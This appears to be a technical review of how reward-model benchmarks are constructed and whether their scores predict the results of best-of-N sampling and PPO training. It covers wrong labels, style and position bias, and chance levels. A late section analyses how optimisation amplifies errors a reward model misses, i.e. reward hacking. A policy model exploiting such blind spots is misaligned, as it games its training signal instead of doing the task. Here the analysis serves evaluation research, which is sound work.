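### Searching for wrong labels

The answers of many models can help to find the wrong labels that remain. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together from a table of who got what right. Here the students are models, and a "right" answer is one that matches the benchmark's label. The probability that a model of ability θ matches the label is

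P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The parameter b is the item's difficulty, and the parameter a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor c is the probability for a very weak model, and the ceiling d is the probability for a very strong one.

Stronger models should match a correct label more often than weaker models do, and a wrong label less often. Land and Bikel fitted each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 100% and once with it fixed at 0%. If the floor is 50%, the first curve rises from 50% to 100% as ability grows, and the second falls from 50% to 0%. They flagged an item when the falling curve fitted better, and ranked the flagged items by how much better it fitted.

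This flagged 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. To check them, the researchers had GPT-5.4 weigh strong models' arguments for and against each label. Excluding matters of taste, it judged 95% of the top 200 items to be mislabelled. It judged 81% of all 874 to be either mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

GPT-5.4 is a strong model, so it may share the misconceptions of the strong models whose disagreement produced the flags. Land and Bikel also read every item above a stricter threshold themselves, except those in one expert-written science test. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many of the failures but sometimes endorsed a label when "matter of taste" would have been more accurate.

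| Subset | Source of the wrong answers | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, reasoning | Hand-made bugs; natural errors in mathematics | under 1% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | Natural errors by GPT-4o | 1–3% |
| RM-Bench, programming | Natural errors by GPT-4o | 10–12% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | Natural and prompted errors | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | Answers to a reworded prompt | 10% |
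| RM-Bench, chat | Edited errors | 13–32% |

The two programming sets use the same problems and automatic tests, yet RM-Bench has far more doubtful labels. In RewardBench, the chosen program is a reference solution, and someone inserted an error into it to make the rejected one. In RM-Bench, the chosen program is GPT-4o's own, and the only evidence that it is correct is that it passed the tests. One of these programs, in JavaScript, should return two counts but ends with `return (evenCount, oddCount)`, which returns only the second. The rejected program returns both. Some of the flagged programming pairs are matters of taste, but edited errors still have a real advantage, because weak tests do less harm when the builder starts from a solution already known to be right.

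Inserting an error can also fail, as it did in one of the chat pairs. The prompt asks for a sorting program with an explanation, and the chosen answer describes "a merge sort-like approach" where the rejected one describes "a divide-and-conquer approach". Merge sort is a divide-and-conquer method, so the change introduced no error, but the pair still passed the annotators' check.

Wrong labels lower the scores of good reward models and compress the differences between models. If a share m of the labels is wrong and a reward model prefers the truly better answer with probability a, whatever the label, its measured accuracy is

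(1 − m)a + m(1 − a).

In the worst chat group, Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the pairs. If all of those labels were wrong, a perfect reward model would score 68%. Two models with true accuracies of 90% and 70% would score 64% and 57%, because when a share m of the labels is wrong, the gap between two models' accuracies is multiplied by 1 − 2m.

Builders shouldn't delete the flagged pairs unread, because that would remove some of the hardest valid errors in a test. An error that fools strong models more often than weak ones makes accuracy fall as models get stronger, just as a wrong label does. In the expert-written science test, whose labels Land and Bikel treat as correct, the method still flagged 6 of 165 items, apparently because weak models guessed while strong ones settled on the same tempting wrong option.

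Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference tests, compared with 38% for its peers. It scored 98.4% on Focus. If its accuracy was the same on the 407 Focus items that Land and Bikel used, it disagreed with only about 7 of those labels, so it agreed with at least 35 of the 42 they flagged. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may overlap with the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it towards them, but they can't tell which because the data isn't public.

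### Nine pairings of the same two answers

Earlier tests often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by detecting the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both answers in about four fifths of their pairs. The exceptions are the 284 safety pairs with harmful requests, where GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful reply.

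They then made three versions of every answer: a short one, a long one in plain text, and a long one with headings, bold type and lists. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. In the three "Easy" pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In the three "Normal" pairs the styles match, and in the three "Hard" pairs the wrong answer is more elaborate. The table shows accuracy on the chat prompts.

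| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 72.9 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 78.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 86.2 | 75.4 | 52.1 | 71.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 69.5 |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 93.4 | 63.2 | 10.8 | 55.8 |
| Tulu 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.6 | 54.3 | 12.6 | 51.5 |

Skywork's accuracy varies by 61 points across the groups of pairings, although every group uses the same answers with the same errors. It scores 22 points above SOLAR on the Easy pairings and 46 points below it on the Hard ones. A reward model that ignored content and always preferred the more elaborate answer would score 100% on the Easy pairings, 50% on the middle group and 0% on the Hard ones, and its 50% average would match random guessing. The Tulu model comes close to this pattern, so its average alone would suggest that it had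 learned nothing, although it has learned a strong preference for elaborate answers.

A test that takes its correct answers from a strong model and its wrong ones from a weak model probably resembles the Easy pairings, since stronger chat models tend to write longer, more heavily formatted answers. If so, the test favours reward models like Skywork over ones like SOLAR.

Part of the drop in chat accuracy from Easy to Hard comes from flawed test pairs. The short correct answers average 40 tokens, while the long wrong ones average 406 in plain text and 489 with formatting. Some of the short versions no longer answer the question. For a request to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the short "correct" answer is one sentence that restates the task, and the rejected answer is a working program. The flagged pairs in that worst chat group (32%) are all Hard ones. In Land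 and Bikel's panel, every general-purpose model disagreed with the label on 27 items, 15 of which are Hard chat pairs from RM-Bench.

The mathematics pairs are better evidence of a bias towards style, because Land and Bikel flagged only 3% of the Hard ones and even the short versions average 319 tokens. Skywork scores 87.6% on the Easy mathematics pairs and 28.4% on the Hard ones.

Even the Normal pairings don't fully control for length in chat, where the long wrong answers are about 16% longer than the long correct ones. In mathematics, the lengths match almost exactly.

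### Changing the form but not the correctness

RM-Bench compares answers in different styles. Another way to measure the effect of form is to rewrite both answers in an existing test in ways that shouldn't change which is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench pairs, including paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors, putting quotation marks around prompts and answers, and renaming the variables in a program. Seven trained scorers and three judge models lost accuracy across the three broad kinds of change. The scorer that was best on the original pairs was no longer best after 18 of the 28 changes.

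Pairs with natural errors can still contain surface cues that distort accuracy. The rejected answers in RewardBench's mathematics pairs contain natural errors, but every chosen solution puts its final answer in a box and every rejected one puts it under a heading that reads "Answer". Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case. A rough estimate of the format's effect assumes that the reward model follows the format in a share s of pairs and judges the content in the rest, where it is right with probability t. Then s + (1 − s)t = 0.95 and (1 − s)t = 0.73, so s is 22% and t is about 94%. If the format had favoured the correct answer only half the time, the reward model would have scored about 84%.

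Wu and colleagues also trained three reward models. They trained one in the standard way, one with paraphrased answers added to the training data, and one with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. The table compares the standard and penalised models on the original pairs and on the changed pairs, averaged over the changes.

| RewardBench group | Standard, original | Standard, changed | With penalty, original | With penalty, changed |
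|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The standard model wins all four groups on the original pairs but loses three on the changed pairs, so which model looks better depends on the wording of the test.

Some of the changes are unrealistic. One shifts every letter of the prompt 13 places along the alphabet, which few users would do. The average also depends on the mix of changes, just as an overall score depends on the mix of error types. Paraphrasing is closer to ordinary variation, and it lowered the standard model's score by 5 to 12 points. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. A paraphrase could remove an error that consists of one wrong word.

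Form also affects scores for individual steps. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin et al., 2026) tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems. Llama 3 wrote the solutions, and for half of them the researchers prompted it to put an error in the middle of a correct solution. They changed each solution in three ways that should not affect its correctness: adding steps that restate or re-check earlier ones, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and adding phrases such as "clearly". The table shows how strongly the scores correlate with correctness, and how often a change raised a solution's score by more than 10%.

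| Process reward model | Correlation, original | With added steps | Reordered | Scores raised by added steps | Scores raised by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-PRM | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
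| RLHFlow PRM | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The confident phrases mattered little, lowering the correlation by at most 0.02. Extra steps can raise a score through simple arithmetic when the reward model averages its step scores. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m steps with an average score of r′, the overall score changes by

m(r′ − r) / (k + m).

Adding four restatements that score 0.9 each raises an eight-step solution's average from 0.6 to 0.7 without correcting anything. Restatements of correct steps are easy to approve, so padding could plausibly let a wrong solution outscore a concise correct one.

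Some of the reordered solutions that remained after filtering were probably worse than the originals, so a reward model would have been right to lower their scores. Three annotators checked 500 of the changed solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones were no longer valid. Shihab and colleagues report removing invalid cases, but they removed only 313 solutions for all reasons together, while 11.3% of the original 5,000 would be about 565.

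### Length of the answer and place of the error

Test builders choose where to insert an error and how long the surrounding answer is. *Long-form RewardBench* (March 2026) varies both in a test with inserted errors and reports that reward models' performance depends on each.

Solution length can affect accuracy when a reward model averages its step scores. If a wrong step scores 0.1 and every other step scores 0.9, a five-step solution with one error averages 0.74, which is 0.16 below the correct version. In a 40-step solution, the same error lowers the average by only 0.02, and small differences in the other steps' scores can easily outweigh that. Using the lowest step score as the overall score avoids this problem, but then one unfairly low step score gives a correct solution a low overall score.

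A test with errors in only one place can't show how an error's position affects accuracy. The inserted errors in EST-PRM are all in the middle of the solution, as are the wrong numbers in the audit by Taşaltı and colleagues. A test builder could choose each error's position at random and report accuracy separately for early, middle and late errors. This requires no wrong answers beyond those the editing program already produces.

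### Chance levels

An accuracy of 40% is worse than guessing on one test and much better than guessing on another. Chance level is 50% on preference pairs and 25% on RewardBench 2's sets of four. To compare the two, a tester can calculate

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. By this measure, 60% on pairs and 40% on sets of four are equally good, at 0.2. This corrects for guessing but not for the extra difficulty of beating three wrong answers. A reward model that beats each wrong answer 80% of the time would beat all three only 51% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

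Chance level is also 25% in FormalRewardBench, where a judge must pick the correct proof in both orders. Ulusan and colleagues write that most models are at or below the random baseline, which is true if the baseline is 50% but not if it is 25%. Of the seven models in the earlier table of accuracy by type, six score below 50% overall, but only Gödel-Prover-V2-32B (24.4%) and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (9.4%) score below 25%. With 250 pairs, a random guesser would usually score between about 20% and 30%, so Gödel-Prover's result is indistinguishable from guessing.

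The 25% baseline doesn't suit every model either, because it assumes that the second choice is independent of the first. A judge that knew nothing about mathematics but always preferred the proof with more lines would choose the same proof in both orders, and would score 50% if line count were unrelated to correctness. A judge that always picked the first proof would score zero. In general, a judge that doesn't know which proof is correct scores k/2, where k is the share of pairs in which it chooses the same proof in both orders.

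### Position bias

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B strongly favors whichever proof comes first. It picks the correct proof 94.9% of the time when that proof is first and 9.8% of the time when it is second. Its reported accuracy would therefore be 95% if the correct proof always came first, about 52% if the order were shuffled, and 9.4% if the model had to pick correctly in both orders.

These three percentages fit a total of 234 pairs, not 250, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that Ulusan and colleagues left 16 pairs out of some overall figures. They correspond to 222, 23 and 22 successes, enough to work out what happened in every pair. The table compares this model with RISE-Judge-7B, which depends much less on order.

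| | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | RISE-Judge-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 22 | 80 |
| Wrong in both orders | 11 | 101 |
| Choice changed with the order | 201 | 69 |
| Accuracy, both orders required | 9.4% | 32.0% |
| Expected from an equally consistent guesser | 7.1% | 36.2% |

RISE-Judge scores above a fixed guessing baseline of 25%, and DeepSeek-Prover scores far below it. When each model is compared with a guesser as consistent as itself, both are close to chance. DeepSeek-Prover is slightly above and RISE-Judge slightly below, but neither difference is statistically reliable. DeepSeek-Prover's score is very low because its verdicts hardly ever depend on the proofs themselves.

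RISE-Judge won 48 of the 50 Python pairs, so its total means it was right both times on 32 of the 200 Lean pairs and wrong both times on at least 99. This is a steady preference for the wrong proofs, and a developer would need a different remedy for it than for DeepSeek-Prover's problem. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two problems, but publishing the three counts for each model would make the difference visible.

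### Ties

When a model scores each proof separately in FormalRewardBench, equal scores count as a failure. RM-Bench has the same rule, but it matters little there because trained scorers produce finely graded numbers. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gives a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat 4.48 and a copy with one wrong word 4.47. This counts as a success, but if the scores were rounded to one decimal place, they would tie and count as a failure.

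A language model that rates answers from 1 to 10 often gives both answers in a pair the same score. If ties count as failures, a model that ties on a share u of pairs and guesses on the rest scores (1 − u)/2 on average. A judge that randomly gives each proof an 8 or a 9 ties half the time, so its chance level is 25%. A judge that ties on 60% of pairs and is right on 80% of the others would score 32% if ties count as failures and 62% if each tie counts as half a win.

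Ties may also explain the overall accuracy of 50.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash under separate scoring. The model won 28 pairs, which gives 50.9% only if 195 of the 250 pairs are left out. If those 195 pairs were ties, the figures by type follow the stated rule, but the overall figure excludes ties. Counting each tie as half a win would give 50.2%. Missing or unreadable replies would produce the same numbers, and only the raw replies could show which happened. Either way, 28 wins against 27 losses is no evidence that the model can tell a correct proof from a wrong one when it scores them separately.

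## Whether benchmark scores predict results in use

How a test is built can change a reward model's score by tens of points, and the test alone can't show which version is right. Researchers can check by using the reward models and seeing whether those with higher scores give better results. They have done this for best-of-N sampling and for reinforcement learning, and the findings differed.

In best-of-N sampling, all the reward models choose from the same answers and researchers grade their choices, so the comparison takes little compute. Reinforcement learning takes more, because researchers have to train a language model with each reward model and then grade the results. They usually use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), typically with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

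### Seventeen reward models in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues ran both tests with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open language model. For best-of-N sampling, it wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets, including mathematics, code and factual questions, and each reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. They deliberately used a weak language model because stronger ones got more of the 16 answers right, which left less for a reward model to distinguish. The 0.87 correlation may therefore not hold for stronger models.

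For reinforcement learning, they ran PPO with 17 reward models. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Language model's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that started from Tulu models and trained on matching prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Five with another starting model or other training prompts | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 |
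| Three trained on flipped preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, raised the language model's average by 0.4 points, and one that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the language model. Three of the five mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu. The other two started from Tulu but trained only on the Skywork preference pairs, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

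They also scored the 17 reward models on four other sets of pairs: the original RewardBench, RM-Bench, and the two halves of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. One half of PPE consists of users' votes and the other of natural errors. Scores on the five sets correlated at 0.89 to 0.98. At first sight, this suggests that the source of the wrong answers matters little, since RewardBench has hundreds of hand-made bugs and PPE has no injected errors.

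### How very bad models inflate a correlation

Malik and colleagues included, as a control, three reward models out of 17 that were trained on data with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The worst of these scores 6.1% on RewardBench 2, where guessing would score roughly 25%, because it learned to prefer worse answers. Any sensible test will rank it last, so any two sensible tests will agree on its rank.

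Suppose two tests each measure the same ability plus an independent chance error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of σ, the expected correlation between the tests is

σ² / (σ² + 9).

With σ = 3 this is 0.5, and with σ = 12 it is 0.94. The tests are equally accurate in both cases.

When the three flipped models are removed from the published table, leaving 14, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes falls from 0.89 to 0.46. RewardBench 2 still correlates well with the other sets, at 0.90 for RewardBench, 0.81 for PPE's natural errors and 0.78 for RM-Bench. The correlation falls most for the human votes because the 14 reward models have nearly the same accuracy on them, between 59.5% and 63.5%.

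The links to results in use change even more. These correlations are also calculated from the published table.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N, all 17 | Best-of-N, 14 | PPO, all 17 | PPO, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (natural and injected errors) | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 (natural and injected errors) | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench (natural errors, except in chat and safety) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.85 | −0.72 |
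| PPE, natural errors | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.78 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.29 |

With all 17 models included, every benchmark appears to predict PPO results well, but without the flipped models, every correlation is negative. The negative correlations come from the mismatched reward models, which happen to have high benchmark scores and poor training results, so they don't show that accuracy does harm. Among the nine matched reward models, the trained language models differ by only 1.2 points, which leaves almost no difference for benchmark scores to predict.

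The two sets without injected errors predict best-of-N results best, and the original RewardBench predicts them worst. This is weak evidence in favour of natural errors. Most of RewardBench's shortfall comes from the two reward models trained only on Skywork pairs, which score 87 and 88 on RewardBench but pick poor answers. Without them, RewardBench's correlation is about 0.80. Malik and colleagues say the Skywork collection produces reward models with very high scores on existing benchmarks, so the shortfall may come from tuning to the benchmark. The evidence is also weak because PPE's natural-error half shares two sources of prompts, MATH and IFEval, with the best-of-N test.

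A wide spread of ability may also explain one of the highest correlations in this literature. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.981 between its accuracy and success in a search task for agents that operate websites, across five models ranging from GPT-4o to the much smaller Phi-3.5-vision. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports much lower rank correlations, 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, though both are higher than those of the two benchmarks it compares itself with. All its rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were ranked. With so few models, even 0.37 is indistinguishable from no relationship.

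### The argument for unforced errors

Frick and colleagues designed PPE partly in reaction to injected errors. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a blog post about the benchmark, they object that altering a reference answer produces pairs unlike those a reward model scores during RLHF. In their paper, they call such mistakes "forced errors" and argue that forcing them biases both how errors look and how they occur. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) raises a related concern about any fixed test. A reward model's accuracy on other models' answers may be misleading, because during RLHF it scores only the current language model's answers to the training prompts.

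PPE's first half has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. For the second half, four language models answered questions from five existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 answers by the same model, and an automatic check marks each one right or wrong. None of the errors were deliberately inserted. Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers, so PPE too lacks the errors that models make on problems they almost never solve.

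The PPE study tested whether the benchmark predicts training results, using nine reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the answer it scored highest became the chosen answer, and another answer, at a randomly drawn rank, became the rejected one. Nine copies of the language model were then trained on these pairs, one copy per reward model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs instead of scoring new answers during training. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. The trained models' ratings ran from 1172 to 1216, against 1178 for the untrained model, and four of the nine reward models brought no improvement.

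The correlation between PPE scores and these ratings reached 0.77. For RewardBench the correlation was negative.

This is the most direct support for natural errors, since real users judged the trained models. But with nine reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, which narrows the range of RewardBench scores and weakens any correlation with them. This is the reverse of the flipped-model problem, though a narrower range alone shouldn't turn a positive relationship negative.

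A bigger difficulty is that PPE differs from RewardBench in more than its errors. PPE's votes come from the same website as the final ratings, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts come from the same pool of conversations as the votes. Accuracy on the votes predicted the ratings best. Accuracy on the automatically checked natural errors, which are the better test of the argument against forced errors, predicted them less well. I calculated the correlation between this accuracy and the ratings from the published averages. It is about 0.6, or about 0.4 without Athene-RM-70B, the strongest reward model on both measures.

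*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides a second check. Its pairs come from real users' prompts and the answers of 14 language models, scored by GPT-4, with no inserted errors. Each reward model picked the best of five answers, and three outside tests, MixEval, Arena-Hard and AdvBench (which covers safety), measured the quality of the picks. Reward models' rankings on RMB correlated positively with these results, while their rankings on RewardBench correlated poorly.

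Zhou and colleagues also found that lists with one winner and several losers generally predicted the results better than pairs did. This suggests that a test's format matters as well as its errors, and RewardBench has only pairs. GPT-4's labels matched human choices in only 75% to 78% of a sample. Arena-Hard also normally uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, so agreement between the labels and the judge may partly reflect preferences that GPT-4 models share. Zhou and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable.

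### Accuracy and regret in an artificial setting

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the cost of human judges by letting a reward model stand in for human preferences. They trained ten reward models on the same data, each with a different share of the labels flipped. Each of the ten in turn supplied the "true" reward, and the other nine acted as imperfect copies of it. For each of the 90 combinations, they optimised a language model against the copy and calculated

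The ratio is the change in true reward after optimising the copy, divided by the change in true reward after optimising the true reward itself. Both changes are measured from the start of optimisation.

A value of 1 means that nothing is lost by relying on the copy. Wen and colleagues call the shortfall from 1 "regret", and they asked how well a copy's accuracy predicts it.

Accuracy on RewardBench's prompts and answers had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the best-of-N results and 0.61 with the PPO results. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different regret. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. It may be weaker still in practice, because their reward models differ only in how many labels were flipped, while real ones differ in their strengths and weaknesses.

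They also replaced RewardBench's answers with new ones from a single language model, which is relevant to the claim that test answers should come from the model being trained.

| Source of the test answers | Rank correlation, best-of-N | Rank correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's own answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, the model they optimised | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
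| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Scores on answers from the optimised model itself predicted best-of-N results worst and PPO results best, though the lead for PPO is within the margin of error. Scores on RewardBench's own answers, many of which contain injected errors, predicted both well. This counts against the view that only natural, up-to-date answers can predict results. However, the stand-in for human preferences decided which answer in each pair was better, so if it missed a hand-made bug, a copy of it was not penalised for missing the bug too. The experiment measures agreement between two similar reward models, which is weak evidence of whether either can find errors.

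### Why training changes the errors

If a reward model's mistakes were pure chance, accuracy would tell a developer nearly everything. Wen and colleagues analyse this case by assuming that the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. An answer's expected true reward is then a fixed fraction d of its score. They calculate the relationship between d and pair accuracy a numerically, but it also has an exact form:

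d = cos²(π(1 − a)).

The share of a gain in score that is also a gain in true reward, d, is about 0.10 for a reward model with 60% accuracy, 0.5 at 75%, and about 0.90 at 90%. At 75% accuracy, the true reward still rises with the score, but only half as much.

In some of the experiments, the true reward fell as best-of-N sampling became more selective. With one of the ten reward models as the standard, it fell for nearly all the copies. Random noise can't cause this decline, so the copies must have scored certain bad answers too highly, and stronger selection picked those answers more often.

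In an invented example with two types of error, a language model gets 60% of its answers right. Another 20% contain a type of error that the reward model catches, and it scores these answers 2 points below correct ones. The last 20% contain a type that it misses, and it scores these half a point above correct ones. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model has a known ideal solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(score / β). A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

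| | Correct | Caught errors | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| β = 2 | 64.5% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| β = 0.5 | 52.3% | 0.3% | 47.4% |
| β = 0.25 | 28.9% | 0.0% | 71.1% |

Light training helps by removing the errors the reward model catches, but harder training does damage because the errors it misses become dominant. The reward model judges 50% of pairs correctly when their errors match those present before training. It would judge fewer than 1% correctly if the pairs contained the errors that remain at β = 0.5. Even a perfect sample of natural errors taken before training would therefore have poorly represented the errors left afterward.

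This weakens the case for natural errors as well as for injected ones. It also gives builders a reason to test rare errors, as the defenders of ability tests propose. An error type that makes up 0.1% of answers barely affects the score on a realistic benchmark. But if the reward model scores it 3 points above everything else, training at β = 0.5 raises it to about 29% of answers. Only a test that includes this type on purpose is likely to reveal the problem before training. Builders needn't include every conceivable mistake, because training can reinforce an error only if the language model makes it often enough.

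Two of Frick and colleagues' results fit this account. On programming problems, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew. When they compared ways of summarising accuracy across categories of prompts, the lower scores predicted training results better than the average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that the language model can exploit any weak category. Nine reward models are too few to establish that, but the result is a good reason to publish a reward model's lowest per-type accuracy next to its average.

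The 32 answers per prompt in PPE are a partial remedy, because choosing the best of many imitates the pressure of training. Wen and colleagues give a formula for how far best-of-N sampling moves the answers from the original distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence:

log N − (N − 1)/N.

Choosing the best of N responses shifts the language model's output distribution by a KL divergence of about 0.19 nats for N = 2 and 2.5 nats for N = 32. Frick and colleagues report that the second figure is close to the shift that PPO causes. A developer can go further by collecting errors the language model makes partway through training and testing the reward model on them.

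Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy predicted PPO results best when the chosen answers ranked near the top and the rejected ones in the middle. For best-of-N sampling, it predicted results best when the chosen answers were middling and the rejected ones poor. PPO pushes the language model towards answers that score highly, so the reward model's mistakes in ranking good answers matter more for PPO. A correct answer paired with a copy containing one subtle error may be a fair imitation of the pairs that best predict PPO results.

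### Comparing injected and natural subsets directly

None of these studies scored the same reward models on injected and natural errors for one task and then compared how well each score predicted results in use. The nearest evidence compares different tasks. In RewardBench 2, the Factuality subset, which mixes natural and prompted errors, had the highest correlation with best-of-N results. The Focus subset, whose wrong answers are all injected, had one of the lower correlations. Malik and colleagues say this is because their best-of-N tests don't measure the skill that Focus tests.

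Wen and colleagues' results by category suggest the opposite. Accuracy on RewardBench's programming prompts had a rank correlation of 0.72 with best-of-N results and 0.53 with PPO results on the same prompts. For mathematics, where RewardBench's errors are natural rather than inserted, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.15. But programming and mathematics differ in many other ways, and the error margins suggest that this test used freshly sampled answers, in which case the programming pairs no longer contained the hand-made bugs.

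Malik and colleagues already have most of the data for a direct comparison, because their factuality subset contains both inserted and natural errors and they have best-of-N results for 113 reward models. They could score each reward model separately on the two kinds of error and calculate how well each set of scores correlates with the best-of-N results, leaving out any reward model that scores below chance. With 213 natural cases, each reward model's accuracy would have a margin of error of up to 7 points, which is acceptable with more than 100 reward models. The same comparison for reinforcement learning would need many more than 17 training runs, all with reward models that match the language model.
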